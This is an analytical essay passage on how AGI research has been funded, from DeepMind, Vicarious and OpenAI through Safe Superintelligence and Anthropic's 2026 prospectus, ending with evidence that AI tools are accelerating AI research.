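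Universities also paid for many of the early projects. In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, reported that a worldwide search had found 45 projects that aimed to build AGI. They were spread across 30 countries, mostly in companies and universities. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a publicly funded European research programme. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries, with a larger share in private companies. Some of the increase came from projects that the first search had missed. Both surveys counted projects rather than funding, so a small university group counted as much as DeepMind.

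### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Their early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the screen and the score, without instructions for any particular game. The next month Google bought the company for a reported £400 million. Investors who had been prepared to wait for AGI got their return in about four years, from the sale of the company rather than from customers.

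Google then spent far more running DeepMind than it had paid to buy it. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, together more than twice the purchase price. Its parent also wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million on revenue of £826 million. That revenue came from other companies in the same group, so the profit depended on what the parent chose to pay for DeepMind's work.

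This support gave the researchers a great deal of freedom. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2017 it produced AlphaZero, which no customer had asked for. AlphaZero used a single algorithm to beat specialised programs at several board games, starting with no examples of human play.

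The freedom had limits, though. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and turned the combined group towards language models. By then Google had waited nine years, longer than most investors would have.

### Vicarious

Vicarious began in California in the same year as DeepMind, and Musk backed it too. Its founders, Scott Phoenix and Dileep George, wanted to build general intelligence from ideas about how the brain processes vision. They registered it as a type of California corporation whose directors can pursue a stated purpose besides profit. Investors put in well over $100 million across several rounds, including $40 million in 2014 from Mark Zuckerberg and others.

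In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Its researchers published the method in *Science* four years later and showed that it needed far fewer training examples than deep learning. The result was interesting as research on learning, but there is little lawful market for software that breaks CAPTCHAs.

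Vicarious moved into robotics and supplied robot arms that picked and packed goods. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, bought most of Vicarious for a reported $100 million, less than Vicarious's investors had put in. George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind.

DeepMind and Vicarious had similar aims and some of the same backers, and both ended up under the same parent. DeepMind got there after four years, at a large profit to its investors, and Vicarious after 12, at a loss. The timing of their demonstrations probably mattered. DeepMind's Atari program used deep learning just as large companies were competing to hire people who understood it, whereas Vicarious had bet on a different method.

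### OpenAI before its first product

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its backers, including Musk, said they had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $135 million in donations. That would have paid for Goertzel's 33-person project for 27 years. But by 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, mostly for computers. They fell out with Musk over who should control the organisation, and he left the board in early 2018.

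In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise the money. Fortune (2024) describes the structure as a compromise that capped investors' returns and kept the nonprofit's board in control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get whatever was left over. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in San Francisco that May that the company had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might earn some. He said that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make a return for its investors. People laughed, and he admitted it sounded like a television comedy.

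Funding AGI research without a product has some logic, because finding a business for a machine that can do most valuable work should be one of the easier problems. The weakness is that investors have to pay for all the research before they learn whether it will succeed, as on the threshold curve. OpenAI's investors were not in that position for long, because the company began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020.

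Most of the research behind that product dates from before OpenAI had one. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on eight graphics processors in about a month, which a donor could easily afford. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The idea was cheap to test but very expensive to scale up, and the nonprofit ran short of money at about the time it needed to scale up.

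This is good evidence that research without a product can lead to a very profitable technique, but weaker evidence that researchers do better without customers. OpenAI also used its freedom to train a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and neither project became the basis of its later systems.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and left the following May. In June 2024 he, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product" and says its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressures.

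Sutskever made the promise more explicit to Bloomberg. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence, and that the company "will not do anything else up until then". He wanted to avoid looking after a large, complicated product while competing in a "rat race". This is close to Yudkowsky's 2002 argument, but Sutskever had far better access to money.

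That September SSI raised $1 billion, enough to have funded Goertzel's team for 200 years. According to Business Day (2024), SSI had ten employees and a reported valuation of $5 billion, and Gross said it would spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing anything to market. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that month that Alphabet, Google's parent, and the chip maker Nvidia had also invested.

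Only a very large success would justify such a price. Suppose an investor wants a return of 20% a year for ten years, which means the money must grow to 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or 6.2, times its original value. If SSI has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and is otherwise worthless, success has to return 62 times the investment. Someone who bought in at a $5 billion valuation would need SSI to become worth $310 billion. Someone who bought in at $32 billion would need it to reach about $2 trillion, and more if SSI issues more shares.

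The Information concluded that investors in companies like SSI must be looking at more than projected revenue. They could also consider Sutskever's record. In 2012 he had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, and he had then led research at the company that made ChatGPT. Goertzel had said he needed an "AGI Sputnik" before donors would take him seriously. ChatGPT became one, and researchers who had worked on language models could then raise money without offering a product. SSI's investors are therefore willing to wait partly because other companies' products have sold.

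Investors may also not have to wait ten years for a return. SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months after backers invested at $5 billion, and in mid-2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the whole company. SSI refused, but having funding without revenue conditions did not stop Meta from hiring Gross for its own superintelligence laboratory.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still liked being able to ignore day-to-day competition, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs, but he gave two reasons why the plan might change.

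Sutskever gave two reasons SSI might do something else before building superintelligence. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. The other was that people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI without seeing it. Reading an essay about a future system does not have the same effect as watching it work. He said that over the past year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance.

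Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of a technology that people had made safe mostly by thinking about it. Sutskever replied that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the plans differ in what they release first.

He imagined that first system as "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an extremely good learner that knows rather little and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. An employer might well take it on, since it would be far more developed than Goertzel's infant. But SSI's plan only postpones the need for customers, because the system would finish its education on the job.

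When asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". Altman gave a similar answer in 2019, but with a joke.

### How much research does $3 billion buy?

Sutskever also argued that a laboratory without a product is at less of a funding disadvantage than it seems. SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Its competitors had raised far more, but they used much of their computing power to answer customers' questions, needed engineers and salespeople, and had researchers spend time on product features. In his view, the gap in what was left for research was much smaller.

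Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. SSI had raised only about half that much in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divides its computing power among many projects, and that showing a new idea works does not require the largest possible computer. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

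Those examples support him on how much it costs to find an idea, but they are less helpful on how to recognise a good one. Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas and modest computing power may not be able to tell which is the next transformer. OpenAI's history suggests that research stops being cheap as soon as one idea looks good.

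### What Nvidia got for its money

For SSI, that point came in the summer of 2026. On 27 July Nvidia announced an investment that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The companies did not disclose the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion. With the two earlier rounds, that would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, although some news reports say $7 billion.

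SSI had no sales for an investor to examine, so Nvidia examined its research. According to NVIDIA (2026), it made the deal after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded work. Private inspection by experts is one way to judge progress on the threshold curve, where income does not indicate it. But nobody else can check what Nvidia saw, and Nvidia had other reasons to invest.

One reason for Nvidia to invest in SSI is that SSI will buy a lot of hardware. Another is that SSI will help Nvidia develop its computing platforms. If SSI spends $4 billion of Nvidia's $5 billion investment on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia's gross margin is 70%, Nvidia gets $2.8 billion back and its stake has a net cost of $2.2 billion. That discount disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. A supplier can be more patient than an ordinary investor because it gets part of its return when the laboratory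 spends the money. It may be less patient when chips are scarce and other customers are paying in full.

### The model that did not appear

In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch a model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on 26 August that the launch might come by early the following week, and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

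Globes also relayed speculation that SSI's model updated its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, while it read. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can use a document that someone gives it but learns nothing lasting from it. A researcher at the University of Toronto wrote on X about using a model from an unnamed company that seemed to remember everything he had written for 15 years. This would fit Sutskever's idea of a system that learns on the job, but people already expect such a system from SSI, so the rumour would also be easy to make up.

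No launch followed, either then or after more rumours in October. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that by 25 November SSI had released no model, product or research paper in 29 months. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. If something does appear, FutureSearch thinks a paper or a demonstration is most likely, and it gives only a 6% chance that a consumer or business product will come first.

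SSI has therefore kept its promise so far. Gross's "couple of years" ended in September 2026, but investors had just given the company more money than it raised in its first two rounds combined.

### Other laboratories with little or nothing to sell

SSI is the most secretive of a large group. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new AI laboratories that raised $40 billion over three years, often with first rounds of a billion dollars. Some of these labs have products, and Radical Ventures has an interest in making the market look active, but the sums are clearly large.

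Two of the biggest AI research startups without a product were founded by researchers who had worked at labs with rich parent companies. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. It is building world models, which are systems that learn how the world works and predict the results of an action. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, without imitating human data. The publication Transformer expects the company to go without a product for quite some time.

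By then both parent companies were competing hard in language models. A parent company can stop funding a line of research even as it gets richer, and outside investors may then be the only ones willing to fund it.

But investors also influence research. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Investors following fashion could steer laboratories towards whatever sounded promising at the last funding round, much as customers steered Voss's system towards flowers and call centres. Investors also seem to favour a small circle of people. GeekWire found that the founders of nearly all of the twelve highly valued start-ups it looked at came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. Someone with Goertzel's record would probably still find it hard to raise $25 million.

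Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her company, Thinking Machines Lab, in July 2025, before it had a product. It started selling that October with a tool for customising language models, and released its first AI model for broad use in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). Nvidia also invested in the company, and announced the investment together with a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

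Investors can quickly stop funding a company. S&P Global (2026) re-examined the ten generative-AI start-ups that were best funded at the beginning of 2024 and found that three were greatly diminished two years later. Some had gone bankrupt, and others had lost their staff to a bigger company. Most companies on its wider list developed models, and several had customers, so having a product did not necessarily save them.

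The newer laboratories also have a deadline that Goertzel did not have in 2010, when nobody else was close to AGI. If a company that sells language models builds AGI first, a better idea that needs five more years may be worth very little. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts that three of six such laboratories, a group that includes SSI, AMI and Ineffable, will not reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. It asks how they can compete when even Google, Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up. They would have to compete by trying something the leaders are not, which is also the best reason to fund them without a product.

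### How long the money lasted

The table gives the time from each company's founding to its first product or its sale. It over-represents companies that attracted attention, since a laboratory that ran out of donations after a year would be hard to find now.

| Company | Source of money | Time before a product or sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Investors, then Google | About 4 years to its sale | Sold for a reported £400 million; large losses until 2019; merged into Google's main AI effort in 2023 |
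| Vicarious | Investors | 12 years to its sale, after a move into robotics | Sold for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in |
| OpenAI | Donors, then investors from 2019 | 4½ years to its first product | Became a seller of language models |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Investors, including Nvidia | Less than a year to its first product | Released its first broadly available model in July 2026 |
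| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia | No product after 29 months | Last known valuation $32 billion; nothing released by 25 November 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Investors | No product by July 2026 | Researching world models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Investors | No product by July 2026 | Researching reinforcement learning |

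## What language-model products have paid for

OpenAI released its first product in June 2020, an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software use GPT-3 over the internet. A developer sent the model some text, and the model returned a continuation. One developer could use the model to summarise contracts, and another could use the same model to write dialogue for games.

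At the launch, OpenAI said commercial products were one way to raise enough money to reach its goal of AGI that benefits everyone. The first of its three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. In 2022, OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million and lost about $540 million, so sales still covered only roughly a twentieth of its costs.

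OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. About a week later OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription. ChatGPT's popularity cannot fully explain the investment, because the two companies had been discussing it before the release. OpenAI's existing sales clearly don't explain it either, since $10 billion was more than 350 times the company's 2022 revenue.

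### Paying and persuading

A product can fund research in two ways. Its revenue can pay for the research directly, or it can persuade investors to pay.

Suppose a company adds $1 billion to its annual sales and keeps 20% of that after the costs of serving its customers. It then has another $200 million a year for research. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual sales, the same growth also makes it worth $20 billion more, so it can sell a 5% stake for $1 billion more than before. In the first year, the extra money from investors is five times the extra money left over from sales. The company might raise nearly as much from investors even if it kept nothing from its sales, as long as they expected that to change.

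Money from investors, however, is less secure than revenue, which keeps paying for research when investors lose interest. If investors decide that an AI company is worth 10 times its sales instead of 20, the company has to double its sales to keep the same value.

A company also does not need a product to persuade investors, as laboratories without revenue have shown. If its sales only impress investors, a good demonstration or a famous founder might have done as well. To find out whether products can pay for AGI research, we need to know how much revenue is left after a company has met its costs.

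### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 that makes the Claude models. It published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which is about ninefold and then twelvefold growth. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The market for language models has grown much faster than even Christiano, an optimist about gradual progress, predicted. He had expected the income of OpenAI's Codex to double roughly every year after an initial rise.

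According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar it earned in early 2025, and $0.48 by the second quarter of 2026. Its compute bill was then four times what it had been a year earlier, but its revenue was nearly 15 times as high. Revenue can grow faster than compute spending partly because more use raises the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters that the prospectus covered. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and Anthropic counts research among those costs. Because of a larger loss in the first quarter, the company still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

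In cash terms, Anthropic's customers paid for all of its research in the same half-year. After using their payments to cover its computers, wages and research, the company had $3.9 billion left from its operations. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that it spent only $482 million more on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. Investors and lenders provided $110.8 billion. The $3.9 billion is only 3.4% of the combined total, but this share understates what customers contributed because it leaves out the payments Anthropic had already spent.

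Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money". By Parekh's figures, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors since it began and still held $131.7 billion at the end of June, so it had used about $9.4 billion of their money. Over roughly the same period, its customers paid it $21.3 billion. By this rough measure, customers supplied about 70% of what Anthropic spent. Tully puts its cash at $122 billion, which would reduce the customers' share to a little over half.

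But nearly all of that customer money arrived after the start of 2025. Before then, Anthropic had raised billions of dollars with total sales of less than half a billion, and it used up $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025. Its early revenue was far too small to pay for its research and can only have helped by persuading investors to fund it.

Anthropic still relies on investors' confidence to cover part of its employees' pay, because a researcher will accept shares instead of salary only if investors are likely to want them later. The company reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. That figure leaves out $2.3 billion in charitable contributions that took no cash and shares given to employees. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion.

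### Why the loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, one of the largest any company has recorded over a six-month period. Most of it was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price then rises tenfold, the investor's claim is worth $10 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic used, the company records the extra $9 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no money. The other shareholders do lose something, because they will own a smaller part of the company after the exchange, but this takes no money away from research.

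*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the loss. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to agreements to buy such notes. Without these two charges, Anthropic would have reported a profit of roughly half a billion dollars. So the loss mainly reflects a rise in investors' valuation of the company between January and June.

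### How much of the computing goes to research

The $0.48 that Anthropic spent on compute for each dollar of revenue paid for both research and serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

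Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, against $16.3 billion of revenue, leaving more than $13 billion for everything else. Research computing took at least $4.45 billion, or 27 cents per dollar of sales, not counting researchers' wages. In the earlier example of a company with Goertzel's research budget and a 20% margin, each dollar of sales supported only 20 to 23 cents of research in total.

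OpenAI divided its computing in a similar way when it was smaller. According to press reports used by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training models and $1.8 billion on running them for users in 2024, plus $1 billion on research computing that it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that research and development totaled about $5 billion that year. By those figures, research took nearly three-quarters of the computing budget.

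Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million, a tenth of its research budget, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for basic research, experiments on how models improve with size, artificial training data and other development work. This split is encouraging for anyone who wants products to fund exploration. It also creates a risk, because a competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip most of the others, match the result for much less money and charge lower prices.

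Anthropic could not stop its research and keep its revenue for long, because more than 80% of that revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). Voss's company could have gone on selling its call-centre product while its research waited. Anthropic's customers want the latest model, so research is one of the costs of keeping them. That gives the research a reliable source of money as long as it leads to better products, but customers would not necessarily pay for ten years of work on an idea that did not improve the products in the meantime.

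### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has grown quickly but has not reached the same point. It reportedly took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion. In 2025 it took in about $13 billion and used up about $8 billion of cash. OpenAI may publish full accounts soon, since Parekh expects it to sell shares to the public in 2027.

OpenAI's computing bill explains much of the gap. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of computing of all kinds for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the year before. That implies a total of about $17 billion for 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue. A popular product can also use computers that would otherwise go to research, even while it brings in money to buy more. These figures suggest that research's share of OpenAI's computing fell from nearly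 three-quarters in 2024 to a little over half in 2025, although a projection and a rounded total are a weak basis for the comparison.

OpenAI therefore uses its revenue to pay for part of its research and to persuade investors to pay for the rest. Its $13 billion in revenue was about 460 times what it had earned three years earlier, a strong argument to give investors even in a year of heavy losses.

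Google has hardly needed outside investors to fund its AI work. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $49 billion on research and development of every kind in 2024 and still made a profit of about $100 billion, mostly from advertising. Advertising profits supported DeepMind through its years of losses and then paid for Gemini. Google does not publish separate accounts for Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers its costs.

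Google is in one way the clearest case of narrow AI paying for AGI research. A search engine that ranks pages by links and clicks is narrow by almost any definition, whereas people disagree about whether Claude and ChatGPT are narrow. But funding the research took one of the most profitable products ever made and owners willing to spend the profits on it. Page and Brin still hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so other shareholders cannot force the company to stop.

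Google also earns money from other companies' models. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so some of that investment can come back as sales, much as Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence can come back as chip orders.

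### The share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders, since the prospectus allowed them to sell shares at the same time. The shares ended their first day at just over $97, as Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported.

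Anthropic's share price reached almost $115 at one point that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The offer price of $83 therefore implies a value of at least $1.4 trillion, or more than 20 times a year's sales at the previous quarter's rate. By selling less than 6% of itself, Anthropic raised 20 times what its operations had brought in over six months. It can now pay for its research from revenue, but it still gets far more money from investors, whom that revenue helps persuade to buy shares.

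Anthropic's investors got little control in return for their money. Yudkowsky worried in 2002 that an investor with voting control would demand a simpler product within six months. Anthropic gave its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. These arrangements protect the research from impatient shareholders, but the company still has to bring in enough money to fund it.

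### Slower growth

A week after the first prospectus, Anthropic added its third-quarter 2026 results. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million.

Anthropic attributed its operating loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation charges took no cash, and without them Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing is more worrying, because demand can grow faster than a company can find a cheap way to serve it.

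Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company expects growth to slow further, perhaps significantly.

The table fills in the earlier quarters from the annual and half-yearly totals.

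| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | not given |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

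Growth had slowed to about 50% once before, at the end of 2025, and then revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. One slow quarter is therefore not much evidence of a lasting change. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' and expects growth to pick up again. If that is right, the quality of a company's latest model can quickly affect how much money it has for research.

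### Bills for the next 20 years

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has ever earned. Its first prospectus listed commitments of about $800 billion, almost all for computing, and the amended version raised this to $895.4 billion. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

The payments stretch over about two decades and would average $45 billion a year. To keep its computing costs at the second quarter's $0.48 per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $93 billion a year, against $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. But some of the largest contracts are much shorter. Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's specialised chips. If all the payments fell due over ten years, Anthropic would need about $187 billion a year in sales to keep the same ratio. It would reach that with three more quarters of 47% growth, but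 if sales stayed flat for a few quarters, it would have computers it could not afford.

Anthropic could not simply cancel its computing contracts. Tully counts seven, worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That and all the money from the share sale would cover only about half of the $441 billion.

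Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So far they have mostly stayed. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. Spending that rises this fast is probably not yet a settled part of customers' budgets, and it could fall quickly if a rival offered a better model at a lower price.

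Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Azhar does not consider this concentration a major problem, and about 250 customers now spend more than $10 million a year each. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. Based on the nine-month total, it would lose about $2 billion in revenue if it caught every such customer at the start.

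Goertzel could not start his research because nobody would pay for a system that was not yet useful. Anthropic now sells a system useful enough to pay for its research, but the company has bought computers for a business several times its present size, partly because it plans to use AI to improve AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Their revenue has to keep growing at about that pace, or investors will have to pay for the research again.

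## Whether language-model products lie on the path to AGI

Novamente's programmers did one kind of work for customers and another for Goertzel's AGI design, so it was fairly easy to see when customer work interfered with AGI work. This is much harder to see at Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company trains a very large general model and runs some copies for customers and others for its own researchers, who use them to write code, carry out experiments and prepare the next model.

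A language model could lead to AGI in two ways. It could become an AGI with enough improvement, or it could help people build an AGI of a different design. Goertzel doubts that language models will become AGI but accepts that they can help people build it. In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he describes using AI tools before breakfast to write about ten programs to test versions of a new algorithm. Each program would once have taken him half a day. He thinks the tools speed up this kind of prototyping by 20 to 50 times.

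### Selling the tool that builds the next model

A coding assistant edits a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Banks and shops pay for this, and AI laboratories need it too, because most AI research involves writing and running programs. So work that improves the assistant for customers tends to improve it for the laboratory. DEC's XCON, by contrast, could configure computers but could not help anyone write a better expert system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026.

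Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop" and describes it as the core of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had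 found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her account, a model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and researchers improve only the methods. Suppose computing power and methods normally contribute half a unit of progress each per year. To double the total to two units with the same growth in computing power, methods have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If methods normally contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

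Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

*R* = √(*L* × *E*)

Here *R* is the rate at which researchers improve the methods, *L* is the amount of research work and *E* is the computing power for experiments. If *E* stays the same, doubling *R* takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold speed-up for the researchers. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speed-up.

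These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that work and computers matter equally. If work matters twice as much as computers, tripling the rate takes only about five times as much work. People are also not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them. Still, even the bottom of METR's range would mean that a product on sale to the public, or a close variant of it, is already speeding up AI research.

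OpenAI similarly reports that its AI agents do three days' work for each day of work its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

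### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

METR also measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best public models, this was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

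Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The training method helps to explain this. In reinforcement learning, a computer can run a model's program, see whether it passes the tests, and reward the model, thousands of times an hour. Nobody can score the choice of a research direction that quickly, because its results may take years to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

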